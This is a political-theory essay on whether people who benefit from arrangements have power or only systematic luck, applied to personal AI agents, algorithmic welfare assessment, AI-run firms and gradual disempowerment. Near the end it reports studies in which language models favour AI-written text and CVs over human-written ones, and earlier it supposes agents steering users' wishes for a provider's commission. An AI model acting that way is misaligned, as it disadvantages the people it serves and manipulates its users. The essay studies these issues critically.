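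Dowding and Barry also disagreed about how to describe what can stop a group with resources from getting results. A union might have a large strike fund but branches that refuse to cooperate, so that its threats worry nobody. Dowding wanted to treat whatever the union was missing as a further resource. Barry thought this obscured the matter and couldn't be done anyway. He took power to be the ability to get people to do what you want, or to refrain from what you don't want, so a union that couldn't do this had little power.

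No single shopper has power over the baker, so Barry's argument depends on whether a crowd can have power without acting as a single agent. Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* takes up this question for domination, which republican political theorists define as being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, even if they never use it. Philip Pettit's influential account can't explain how investors could dominate a government, because investors as a class are not usually an agent. Jaarte develops a theory in which a diffuse collective can dominate, and the threat of capital flight is an example. If this theory is right, a government could be subject to unchecked power even though no investor intended to control it.

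### What lobbyists think they are doing

These arguments all concern how to classify what business does, and there is some direct evidence on this. In *Business Politics is Usually About Attempts to Exert Influence Rather Than Power*, Bell and Hindmoor (2024) report interviews of about an hour each with 25 people who handled government relations for some of Australia's largest firms. They used Dowding's work to separate power from influence. An actor uses power by making threats or offers or manipulating people. An actor has influence if it persuades others with reasons it sincerely believes, and would not have used just any argument that worked.

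By this standard, the interviewees thought they mostly had influence. They described spending years building trust, and framed their requests in terms of the public interest. They avoided threats because ministers resented being threatened. One compared taking a dispute to the public to pressing a nuclear button. Another pointed out that if business had power over government, it probably wouldn't need to lobby.

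That remark could also support Lukes, who thinks power is most effective when nobody can see it. It fits systematic luck too, because lucky firms wouldn't need to lobby either. All three accounts predict little lobbying. But the interviews show that big firms often do have to work for what they want, so neither luck nor hidden power can be the full explanation.

The same firms can also campaign against a government. When Kevin Rudd's Labor government proposed a tax on mining companies' super profits in 2010, the industry ran an aggressive advertising campaign and public support for the tax slumped. Rudd's party replaced him as prime minister with Julia Gillard, who watered the tax down. After that, an Australian minister wouldn't need a threat from a mining company to think about what it might do. Bell and Hindmoor think one could call this power when a government takes the prospect of such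 an attack very seriously, even though nobody has threatened one. But the prospect may just make the company's arguments more persuasive if the government is only mildly worried.

The lobbyists are probably honest about how they spend their days, and Bell and Hindmoor found them credible. But people in that job have good reason to see themselves as persuaders, and they can't know what ministers say to each other after the lobbyists leave. The ministers would be better witnesses, and Bell and Hindmoor recommend interviewing them next.

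### How to find power that nobody can see

Lukes restated the disagreement in 2021, writing that when people seem to accept domination willingly, Dowding appeals to luck, whereas Lukes thinks power is the likelier explanation. On his view, people reproduce power relations through inaction and habit and across generations. Both the people involved and those who study them may be unable to see this power, and it can be most effective when it is least observable.

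This makes the theory hard to test. If open conflict is evidence of power and the absence of conflict is evidence of even more effective power, nothing could count against the theory. Lukes and Haglund call this a neat paradox for social scientists and insist that evidence must be able to refute any particular claim about hidden power. They also point out that people may adjust their wants to what they think they can get. A survey that found everyone satisfied would therefore not rule out hidden power.

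What people do when they are under less pressure can provide evidence. Lukes used the example of India's Dalits, whom the caste system treated as untouchable. Many seemed to endorse the system, but large numbers converted to Islam or Christianity when they had the chance, so their earlier acceptance can't have been wholehearted. But the example doesn't decide between Lukes and Dowding. Dalits tended to shun the few among them who sought a higher position, so many may have disliked the system but had good reason not to be the first to reject it. That would be a collective action problem, though one the caste system had done much to create.

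Lukes now thinks that he and Dowding disagree less about how the world works than about how to describe it. To settle the dispute, Dowding has proposed that anyone who dislikes his definition of "power" can add a subscript to the word and define it their own way. This would clear up some confusion, but people use the word to decide whom to hold responsible, and adding a subscript wouldn't help them do that.

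### Whether luck takes the matter out of politics

Lukes and Haglund think that the word "luck" is politically harmful. Calling inequality a matter of luck makes it sound like something nobody controls, and people in privileged positions have often been happy to attribute them to chance or to God. Lukes and Haglund point to Scandinavia, where governments face the same need for investment and the same foreign competition as other capitalist countries, yet long periods of social democratic politics led to different distributions of income and welfare. Capitalists' power therefore depends partly on political choices.

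The comparison doesn't refute Dowding, since he says systematic luck depends on how a society is structured, and people can change that structure. His theory also includes politics. His later work holds governments largely responsible for differences between societies in homelessness, gambling and drug addiction, because governments set the incentives that individuals face.

But Lukes and Haglund have a point that the word "luck" can mislead, and "structural advantage" would have caused less confusion. A housing minister who hears that landlords are systematically lucky may well conclude that nobody did anything wrong and that nothing needs to change. Dowding's theory supports only the first conclusion, and even that depends on how the landlords' luck arose.

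### Bosworth's proposal to drop the idea

William Bosworth, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, accepts most of what Dowding says about collective action but thinks Dowding's account would be better without the concept of systematic luck. Bosworth wants to know who governs. Counting resources alone would implausibly suggest that the bottom 99.9 per cent do, because in virtually every country they own more in total than the top 0.1 per cent and have nearly all the votes. Explaining why they don't get their way more often requires asking which groups can coordinate well enough to use what they have.

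Bosworth hypothesizes that whenever a group is systematically luckier than others, this is evidence that some people have a larger share in governing than others, in a way that should worry a democrat. The lucky group may not be to blame, and punishing its members may be wrong, but condemning the arrangement can still be right.

One of his main examples comes from Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century English writer. She thought equal education was plainly in women's interest, and was puzzled that many middle-class women spoke against it. Men seemed systematically lucky, because they could spend public money on educating boys without much resistance. But Wollstonecraft noticed that a woman who seemed too independent risked never marrying. Spinsters had few rights, and some had to work as maids for married women.

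This gave each woman a reason to keep quiet, even if most of them secretly agreed. Bosworth compares such situations with dissent under a dictatorship, where a citizen might rank the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. Others speak out and she stays silent.
2. Everyone speaks out.
3. Everyone stays silent.
4. She speaks out and the others stay silent.

Each person is better off staying silent whatever the others do, so everyone stays silent, even though they would all prefer that everyone spoke. The women's situation was less clear, because each could only guess what the others really thought. Over time, people may also come to believe opinions that others are only pretending to hold.

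Most individual men had done nothing to create this problem. But it was so severe because women could not threaten governments with their votes, and because marriage law denied wives rights to property, income and their own children. Bosworth therefore traces men's luck to men's control over rewards and punishments.

Capital flight shows why he finds Dowding's distinction unhelpful. Suppose ministers already know that a company would leave if they raised its taxes, so they don't raise them. By Dowding's definitions, the company is lucky. If ministers don't know this and the company tells them, it has used information to change their incentives, so it has social power. The company's position is the same in both cases, and only the ministers' knowledge differs.

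Bosworth thinks it matters much more whether the company can make a credible threat. Suppose a new tax would cut its annual profit from £10 million to £6 million. If the company could earn £8 million abroad, it would leave anyway, and telling ministers so would only inform them. If it could earn only £5 million abroad, it would do better to stay, so saying it would leave would be a threat to lose £1 million a year to punish the government. Ministers would believe the threat only if the company could afford the loss and had something to gain from being feared, such as lower taxes in future. Multinational companies can often afford this, but local ones rarely can. Ministers who expect such a threat may never propose the tax, in which case the company doesn't need to make it.

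Bosworth would therefore measure bargaining ability, meaning the capacity to make credible threats and offers. He would count wealth, votes and legal rights, and leave out information, reputation and legitimate authority, which Dowding includes. Scientific advisers changed many people's behaviour during the Covid pandemic, but that influence isn't the kind of inequality that worries democrats.

The philosopher Peter Morriss objected that nobody can measure resources without first knowing how others react to them. A vote is worth a good deal when politicians want to be re-elected and very little when they mainly want a well-paid job afterwards. Bosworth answered that wealth, votes and legal rights are fairly stable because people are ready to punish anyone who ignores them. A plot of land belongs to someone because trespassers face legal punishment, and a vote counts because a government that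 ignored an election could expect mass disobedience. Dowding also defended measurement, noting that engineers design useful devices around convective heat transfer even though it is hard to measure precisely.

Bosworth's proposal improves on Dowding's treatment of capital flight and gives researchers something to count. But he hypothesizes that luck and a larger share in governing go together, and sometimes they don't. In many countries, young children get free schooling and medical care every year without doing anything to obtain them. They have no votes, hardly any wealth, and few legal rights they can enforce without an adult. Their luck is evidence that power is distributed very unequally, but the adults have the power. Systematic luck may well be a sign that some people govern and others don't, as Bosworth says, but it doesn't show which group the lucky people belong to.

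### Rules written by people who have stopped acting

Suppose people pass a law requiring AI-run companies to pay every citizen a monthly dividend, then leave the companies to run themselves, and the money still arrives fifty years later. Lukes and Haglund would be right that this is no accident, since people used their power to bring it about. In Abizadeh's terms, the lawmakers had "structuring power", the power to create or shape social structures, but they had it when they passed the law. The citizens who receive the dividend have power now only if they can change the law, or make a company pay when it stops. The British government moved to limit farmers' inheritance tax relief even though farmers had benefited from it for more than thirty years.

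An old law can still give people power today if someone enforces it. As long as citizens can take a company to court and replace officials who refuse to enforce the judgment, the dividend law is one of their resources, even if none of them helped write it. If AI systems that nobody can replace also run the courts and the police, the payments last only while those systems keep applying the law. The citizens would then be like grandchildren living on a trust fund whose founder is dead. The founder had power when she signed the deed, and her grandchildren have some if they can sue the trustees, but they have only the income if no court will hear them.

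## When humans served by AI are lucky and when they are powerful

Dowding would call grandchildren who can't sue their trustees merely lucky. Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, would ask whether the trustees pay attention to what the grandchildren want. He argued in December 2025 that some people who get their way without acting are powerful, and that Barry and Dowding were wrong to treat all such people as passive beneficiaries.

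The main example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen know his aims so well that they act before he speaks. When a police officer starts building a case against him, they kill the officer without telling him about the threat. The godfather did nothing, and lesser gangsters, who have to bribe and plead with their men, envy him for that. It would be strange to call them powerful and him merely lucky.

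### The welcome test

Abizadeh takes power to be, at its core, the capacity to get what one might want. His "welcome test" for power has two forms. The first applies to past events: an outcome counts as an exercise of a person's power only if the person favoured it. If a man takes out his wallet to give to a beggar and a thief steals it, the man helped to cause the robbery but didn't exercise power, because he didn't want to be robbed.

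The second form of the test is forward-looking and concerns whether an outcome would come about if the person favoured it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill would have got his way over his wife if he had wanted to, because Victorian law let husbands do so. He therefore had power over her, even though he deplored the law that gave it to him.

Abizadeh adds two more conditions for power that people exercise by acting. They must bring about the outcome through something they do intentionally, and their reason for doing it must be suitably connected to their favouring the outcome. Elicitory power, which works without intentional action, requires only the welcome test, but in both its forms. The outcome must suit the person as things are, and outcomes would have to change if the person's wishes did.

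If the godfather's power were just his henchmen's fear of being punished for disloyalty, Dowding could easily accept it as power, since it would rest on a threat in reserve. So Abizadeh describes an old mafioso whose gang has wiped out its rivals, and who can no longer leave his bed or punish anyone. His men still serve him because they can't imagine another life. If he came to want the police officer bribed instead of killed, they would bribe the officer. He therefore passes both forms of the test, although he can't enforce anything.

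Compare him with a woman whose town has a clean-water system that will need no maintenance in her lifetime. She wants clean water and gets it every day. But if she came to want clean kombucha, the pipes would still supply water. Abizadeh says she benefits systematically but has no power over what comes out of the tap.

The second form of the test can distinguish between situations that produce the same record of outcomes. In the last stage of the voting example, a woman had lost her vote, but two AI systems still decided in line with her wishes 90% of the time. Suppose she had come to want the opposite in 100 of those decisions, with everything else unchanged. She would still get her way about 90 times if the AIs read her wishes and follow them nine times in ten, but only about 10 times if they merely happened to share her old wishes.

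### Where Abizadeh and Dowding disagree

Dowding and Abizadeh both judge power by what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, but they choose different circumstances.

Dowding's test would keep the old mafioso's wishes fixed and change what his henchmen want. If they wanted to retire, he couldn't stop them, so by this test he has no real power. Abizadeh keeps the henchmen devoted and changes what the old man wants. The gang would then act differently, so by this test he has a great deal of power.

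In Barry's equation, everything the old man gets is luck because he gets it without trying. Abizadeh in effect divides that luck into a part that would follow the person's wishes and a part that wouldn't, and calls the first part power.

He has a good argument for doing so. In his imagined society, people are attentive to how those with light skin want to be treated. A light-skinned man gets this treatment without effort, while someone with darker skin gets it by buying lightening creams. Buying the creams to get better treatment is an ordinary exercise of power, and the man who never had to buy them can hardly have less power over how people treat him.

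Dowding could answer that the creams only make their user one of the lucky, because both people depend on a prejudice that neither controls. Their position does seem insecure for that reason. But "luck" is a poor description of what they have while the prejudice lasts, because other people adjust to whatever either of them happens to want.

The disagreement matters in practice. Anyone who wants something from the old mafioso's gang has reason to try to change his mind, even though he will never give an order, whereas changing the mind of the woman with clean water would not affect the water supply.

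### Sharing the wishes of the powerful

An obvious objection to the welcome test is that it makes people powerful just for wanting the same things as a powerful group. Abizadeh accepts something close to this. He describes a "little capitalist", a small business owner who would stay where he is for family reasons, whatever happened to taxes. Hundreds of other small owners would leave if the government raised business taxes. The government knows this and keeps taxes low. Nothing about the little capitalist helps cause the low taxes, since he would have stayed anyway.

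Abizadeh says the immobile owner still has power, because the outcomes vary with his preferences. If small businesses came to depend on highly educated workers, and only higher taxes could pay for the schools, the immobile owner would want higher taxes. So would the mobile owners, and the government would raise taxes to keep them from leaving.

The owner's wishes and the tax rate change together only because something else changes both. Much the same is true of Ingham and Kolodny's Jones, who prays for rain whenever the forecast predicts it. To find out whether the owner's wishes matter, we have to change them and nobody else's. Suppose his daughter becomes a teacher, and he alone comes to favor higher taxes for schools. The government would keep taxes low, because the other owners would still leave if taxes rose.

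Abizadeh can reply that he excludes accidental agreement, such as when a neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden. The owner's agreement with the others is not accidental, since people who run similar businesses tend to want similar policies. But this excludes too little. On his view, if Mexico's interests moved with those of the United States for lasting economic reasons, Mexico would have power over what Washington does in the region. Barry used that example to show the difference between power and luck.

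Abizadeh himself suspects that nobody should resent a person whose power comes solely from sharing other people's preferences, although one might still ask that person to help prevent harm. Power that its holder can't direct and doesn't deserve blame for is very close to what Dowding means by luck. It therefore seems better to apply the welcome test more strictly than Abizadeh does, by changing only the wishes of the people whose power is in doubt. The old mafioso still passes, and the small owners pass as a group, but the immobile owner fails when he alone changes his mind.

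### Three questions about any beneficiary

Combining the two authors gives three questions to ask about people who do well under some arrangement:

1. If they wanted something else, would the outcome follow their wishes?
2. If someone challenged what they have, could they respond?
3. What resources do they hold?

The first comes from Abizadeh. The others come from Dowding, who counts an action as a response only if it makes a difference. The second can't replace the first, because people may be able to defend a benefit without being able to change it. A household with a legal right to clean water could sue a company that cut it off, but no court would order the company to supply kombucha. By contrast, the old mafioso can redirect his men whenever he likes but could do nothing if they left.

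Serious challenges are rare, so the best available evidence of people's power is often a list of what they own and are entitled to. However, a group may fail to act together to use its resources.

All three answers depend on which outcome we consider. For example, a person can have complete control over what she eats for dinner but no control over the company that delivers it.

### Personal agents

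The first case is a user who instructs a personal agent, such as one of OpenAI's Dots in ChatGPT. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Users can write rules for what a dot may do. A dot has to ask before it changes a password, permanently deletes data or installs software (Forlini, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, 2026).

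A user who asks the dot for a train ticket to Leeds has ordinary outcome power, because she gets the ticket and would have got one to York if she had wanted to go there. If the dot books the wrong train, she can correct it or take away its access to her accounts. Her resources are her money, the accounts, and the option of switching to a rival such as Meta's Muse or an agent from the startup Instinct.

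She has much less power over OpenAI. In September the company reduced the usage included in its $200-a-month plan, and Forlini found no matching price cut. In November it began sending some of the Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than its best one. A subscriber who disliked either change could complain or leave, and leaving would cost the company one subscription.

Muse has similar limits. Users can adjust how proactive it is and can require it to ask before it buys something or sends an email, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that a separate system called Sentinel determines whether each action goes ahead, stops, or waits for the user's approval. The user and Meta therefore each set some of the limits within which Muse follows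 her instructions.

The second case is a user whose agent anticipates her wishes. Dots and Muse also do this. A dot learns its user's preferences, remembers her past decisions, and contacts her only when something needs her attention. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that learns from conversations and suggests ideas of its own. When OpenAI launched an earlier feature, Pulse, the company's Fidji Simo compared it with human servants, saying that wealthy people have always had assistants who understand their preferences (VentureBeat, *ChatGPT Pulse delivers daily personalized research*). The user's arrangement is roughly the same as the godfather's, and it costs $20 a month.

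Whether an agent gives its user power depends on how closely it follows what she wants *now*. Suppose she stops eating meat and tells nobody. One agent notices the uneaten chicken and changes the grocery order within a week. Another keeps ordering chicken because she bought it all last year. The second agent is following her old preferences, so she has hardly more power over her groceries than the woman in the kombucha example has over her tap.

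An agent might also guess a user's wishes from those of similar people. Abizadeh describes a case in which henchmen find the godfather hard to read but can quickly tell what his son wants. The two invariably want the same thing, so in an emergency the men go by the son, who wants someone killed. On Abizadeh's account, the father still has power, because the men would have worked out his wishes if the son hadn't wanted the killing. But if father and son ever disagreed and the men didn't check, the father would get what his son wanted. Similarly, a user with unusual tastes may get what similar people usually want, so whether the agent checks matters most for users like her.

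She can easily test this by changing her mind about small things without telling her agent, and seeing how long it takes to adjust.

The user can also respond to a bad choice if she notices it, because she can still give her agent instructions. Abizadeh describes a farmer who watches the sky and will switch on her rainmaking machine if the day stays dry. It rains, so she leaves the machine off. He thinks she ensured the rain without causing it. A user who looks through her agent's purchases and would cancel a bad one is like this farmer.

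But an agent that contacts her only when something needs attention gives her little reason to check on it. If she stops checking, she has the godfather's kind of power. If she also forgets how to manage her own affairs and has no other agent to turn to, she is much closer to the position of the old man in bed.

### Public services that choose their recipients

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit phoned Jocelyn Escanuela to offer her a $6,000 grant and someone to help her through her crisis, after a statistical model had identified her as someone in trouble, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025). The offer sounded like a scam. Another resident, Shabree Stewart, learned by letter that the county was offering her a place. Moran, who tells Stewart's story in *County News*, calls the model an artificial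 intelligence algorithm.

The unit began as a pilot in 2020. California Policy Lab's *HPU Early Outcomes Report* (2025) says the lab developed the model after earlier research showed that linked administrative records could identify people at high risk of losing their homes. The lab runs the model on anonymised data. People who enrolled were 71% less likely to enter a shelter or have contact with street outreach teams within 18 months, according to Los Angeles County's *New Report* (2025).

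That figure compares 335 people who enrolled with 1,285 who were eligible but didn't take part, according to Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study*. Nobody assigned them to the two groups at random, and people who answer a stranger's call may differ from those who don't. A randomised trial should settle the question in 2027.

Escanuela's grant was almost pure good luck. The model picks people by risk, so it doesn't matter how much anyone wants the money. A man who is desperate for help but whose records look ordinary gets no call, and he may never learn there was a decision to contest. Wishes count for more after someone enrols, because case managers then tailor the help to each person, according to California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*.

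Australia's system for assessing older people's care needs comes closer to leaving recipients with no appeal at all. An assessor visits and enters the answers in a digital tool, which classifies the person for funding and, for care at home, also sets their priority. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes a rules-based algorithm, so this is automation without machine learning, though that makes little difference to the person waiting for the result.

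In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), assessors have no legal authority to replace the tool's decision, even when they think it is clinically wrong. The Ombudsman didn't test how often the tool's decisions are wrong. The department argues that funds are limited and a standard method shares them consistently. This is a fair point, since assessors using their own discretion can treat similar people differently.

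Older Australians have some recourse. Aged Care Guide reports that reviews affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviews therefore changed more than half of the decisions they ruled on. A recipient with no right of appeal would be lucky if the algorithm classed her generously, but would have no way to challenge it if it didn't.

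Abizadeh might see more power here. He says that in a society whose laws provide basic health care to anyone in need, everyone has the structural power to get that need met, whatever they do. This fits awkwardly with his clean-water example. A health service that allocates care by need would keep offering a patient the same treatment even if she came to want a different one. He could answer that patients can refuse treatment, so receiving it does depend on their wishes. But a patient then controls only whether she accepts the treatment on offer. An older woman in the Australian system can turn down her care package, but she can't get a larger one by wanting it.

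Automated assessment is also spreading to services where people mainly worry about being refused. Hongo (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Experiment* that a US programme has used AI since January 2026 to evaluate requests for certain procedures under Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers older people.

### A shareholder and a city resident

A woman might own 20,000 of the 2 billion shares in a company that AI systems run. Each share pays $3 a year, so she lives on $60,000 without working. She comes to dislike the company's gambling business and would gladly accept a smaller dividend if that business closed. The company keeps it open because the other owners want the profits. Much like the immobile little capitalist, she had been getting her way only because she agreed with the other owners.

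She still has resources that the recipient of public services lacks. If her shares trade at $75, she can sell them for $1.5 million and buy something else. That gives her real power over how she lives, as long as other people want her shares and courts enforce the sale. But she has very little power over the company. If it cut its dividend, she could vote her one hundred-thousandth of the shares against the directors, or sell, probably at a lower price than before the cut. Without voting rights, she could only sell.

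The last case is a resident of a city where AI-run firms use thousands of delivery robots. Soot gets into the robots' cameras and cooling fans, so the firms pay to wash the streets and replace the dirtiest boilers nearby. The resident has asthma and now breathes more easily than he has in years. The firms would still wash the streets at four in the morning even if he and his neighbours came to prefer quiet nights to clean streets. They would stop if they bought cameras that could cope with soot, regardless of the effect on his lungs.

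Dowding and Abizadeh would agree about him. Dowding would call him systematically lucky, because anyone who lives there gets the clean air, and Abizadeh would say that he merely benefits. The residents may also be able to vote in city elections, and might be able to pass a clean-air law if they needed one, as Gary eventually did. But the clean air they have now isn't evidence that they could pass one, even if the mayor takes credit for it.

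The table gives the verdict for one person acting alone in each case.

| Case | Would the outcome follow different wishes? | Could the person respond to a challenge? | Main resources | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who instructs an agent | Yes, within the provider's limits | Yes if the agent errs; hardly if the provider changes the terms | Money, control of accounts, rival agents | Powerful over her own affairs, but not over the provider |
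| User whose agent anticipates her wishes | Yes, if it follows her current wishes | Yes, if she notices and can still give instructions | The same, while she keeps using them | Powerful if the agent follows her; otherwise lucky when it guesses right |
| Recipient of AI-allocated services without appeal | No, though she can refuse | No | None that affects the decision | Lucky |
| Shareholder in AI-run firms | Yes for her own spending; no for the firms' conduct | She can sell, but can't restore the dividend | Wealth, property rights, perhaps votes | Powerful over her spending, lucky in the firms' profits |
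| Resident of a city that AI systems keep clean | No | Not alone | Perhaps a vote in city elections | Lucky |

Dowding and Abizadeh would disagree mainly about the second row. Dowding would say that the user has power because she can step in, and that whatever the agent gets right unprompted is luck. Abizadeh would count that as power too, if the agent would have acted differently for a user who wanted something else. The disagreement matters most for people who can no longer step in, because Dowding would say they have only luck.

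### Agents that shape the wishes they satisfy

These verdicts take people's wishes as given, but an agent that talks to its user every day could also change what she wants and then fully satisfy her new wishes.

Suppose a woman wants to spend 50 of the next 100 weekends at the coast and the other 50 at home with friends. Her agent suggests the coast every Friday, and it persuades her to go on 40 of the weekends when she had meant to stay at home. It then arranges all 100 weekends as she now wants them. Her success is 100% if we measure it by what she wants on Saturday morning, but 60% if we measure it by what she wanted before the suggestions.

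She even passes both forms of the welcome test. She welcomes every weekend, and whenever she insists on staying at home, the agent arranges that instead. But the test shows only that outcomes follow her wishes, so it would completely miss Lukes's third dimension of power, which works by shaping what people want.

The 40 changed weekends aren't enough to show that anything is wrong, because a friend who knew some good beaches might have had the same effect without manipulating her. It would help to change only the provider's interests. Suppose hotels on the coast pay the provider a commission, and one day they stop. If the Friday suggestions stop too, and she goes back to spending half her weekends at home, her wishes had depended on the provider's income. If the suggestions continue because she enjoys the coast, the agent was probably just being helpful.

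Abizadeh recognizes that one person's elicitory power can give other people power too. Outcomes follow that person's wishes, so anyone who can shape those wishes can get the outcomes they want. He also describes a devout tyrant who aims only to carry out his religious adviser's directives and doesn't care what happens to his subjects. In Abizadeh's view, the tyrant still exercises immense power over them. That may be true, but the adviser decides how that power is used. A user who approves whatever her agent proposes has the tyrant's kind of power over her own life, and the agent, or the company that trained it, is in the adviser's position.

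Meta's personal agent, Muse, already offers ideas without waiting for a request, and Meta is developing a library of things to ask it for, based on how people use the app, according to Social Media Today. This isn't evidence that Muse changes what people want, since a list of ideas may simply help new users who don't know where to start. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has also promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. If kept, that promise would remove one of the strongest reasons to steer users, but Meta would still have others, such as wanting people to hand more of their lives over to Muse.

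### Lucky alone, powerful together

Several of the verdicts would change for a group. Dowding's 2021 reply to commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, discusses how powerlessness depends on collective action problems. One shareholder can't close the gambling business, so the answer to the first question is no. It becomes yes for the holders of most of the shares acting together, provided that the AI systems running the company still obey a shareholder vote.

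Older Australians are a real example. None of them could change a classification by arguing with the assessor. But Aged Care Guide reports that 21 federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. The Senate then passed a bill to let humans override the tool, although the governing Labor Party opposed it. By July 2026 the minister had promised his own form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The government now expects to open a review route in January 2027, but only for exceptional circumstances.

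It is hard to say how much of this was due to the power of older people. Opposition senators had their own reasons to embarrass the government, and the Ombudsman was doing its job. Still, older people and their children vote, which gave politicians good reason to care. Each older person had this resource all along, but it was useless during the assessment itself.

In South Africa, people who needed a small emergency grant had even less to bargain with individually. Since 2020 the government had used an automated system to decide who was eligible. The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the #PayTheGrants movement took the government to court, and the High Court found the system unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Hardly any applicant could have paid for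 such a case. Applicants who never heard of the case may still gain from it, so the judgment could be an exercise of power by the movement and luck for most of the people it helps.

#PayTheGrants, like Britain's farmers, had an organisation ready to respond. Subscribers to personal agents would mostly have to start from scratch, like the residents of Gary. Ten million people paying $20 a month would be worth $200 million a month to a provider, and if a tenth of them left together, it would lose $20 million a month and would certainly notice. But each of them would have to give up a useful agent to win a concession that the others would get for nothing.

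Agents might make it easier for users to organise. They could find other users with the same complaint, draft the demands and divide the legal costs, work that used to take volunteers many evenings. But Muse runs on Meta's computers, and Sentinel can block what Muse tries to do online. Users who organised a campaign against Meta through Muse would therefore depend on Meta not to block it. They would do better to use a rival company's agent while one is available.

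## What makes AI-run systems favour humans, and what would end each cause

How long AI-run systems go on favouring humans depends on why they do it. In the same way, if British farmers owed their post-war prices to ministers who wanted more food, anyone trying to predict those prices needed to watch the food supply. An agent may serve its user well because its provider wants her subscription, because its training made it considerate, or because the provider fears a lawsuit, and she would see the same good service in each case. There are at least five possible causes, and several probably work at once.

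### Institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the best-known explanation. People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott, but institutions also serve people because they can't run without human work and thought. This dependence may well matter more than voting, though it is easy to miss because no society has ever been without it. In Dowding's terms, votes and strikes are power, while the benefits of being needed are mostly systematic luck.

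In a rich country, a woman can buy coffee every morning because farmers, sailors and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because somebody pays her for her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and pay has made up around 60% of it for more than a century. Governments depend on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police officers who come from the population can also refuse to fire on it.

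History fits this argument only partly. Slaveholders in the American South needed enslaved workers at least as much as any employer needs staff, and used law and violence to stop them from leaving. People who are needed seem to be treated well mainly when they can withhold what others need from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that institutions have done abhorrent things while depending on people. It claims only that the dependence left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

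Cheap substitutes for human work would end this cause, and they could do so well before machines replaced everyone. A dockers' strike loses its force once the port can stay open without dockers. Firms and families would also stop paying for training in skills that they expected machines to take over, so human workers would become less useful as the machines improved. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much like one funded by oil.

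Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers, with plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process down. Jedlička thinks people would probably resist, as they have before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The people now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Countries will also respond differently, and the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may lessen the disruption there. Fear of advanced AI could even redirect its development before it arrives, an event that Jedlička calls the "social singularity".

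This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly or everywhere at once, but it doesn't refute the mechanism. The looms and threshing machines were adopted despite the revolts, and Jedlička grants that the revolts' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters did better, but the studios still needed them. Strikes would therefore be most effective early on, and less so as employers needed fewer people. Votes and street protests could remain effective for longer, although *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI-run security forces would anticipate and shut down much of the unrest.

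### Developers train models to care about people

If institutions stop needing people, AI systems might still treat people well because developers trained them to. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character the company tries to give them. Anthropic hopes that Claude will care about the people it deals with and about humanity as a whole. For the present, it also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how that company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped.

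These documents describe what the developers want. Training rewards a model for answers that fit the description, but the model may learn something slightly different, so researchers have to test what models actually favour.

In *AI–AI bias* (PNAS, 2025), Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and colleagues tested whether language models prefer text written by language models to text written by humans. They adapted the design of studies that send employers matching job applications under different names. They collected human-written product descriptions, scientific abstracts and film summaries, had language models write their own versions, and asked models acting as assistants to choose between the options. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, GPT-4 as the assistant preferred it in 89% of the product comparisons, 78% of the paper comparisons and 70% of the film comparisons. Human raters chose the AI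 version 36%, 61% and 58% of the time.

The comparison with human raters matters because the AI versions might have been better. Better quality could explain part of the result for papers and films, but for products the raters leaned towards the human-written versions. Only 13 people did the rating, and the models are now very old. The study also doesn't show that GPT-4 favoured AI systems over people, since it was choosing between pieces of text. But a shopkeeper who wrote her own descriptions would have lost sales to one who used a model, even if nobody intended this.

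*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), a later study, found a similar effect in simulated recruitment for 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model that the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Simple changes that made it harder for a model to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half. So this kind of favouritism can be fixed if somebody looks for it and has a reason to fix it.

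Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a life. They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, chosen to predict the model's answers as well as possible:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

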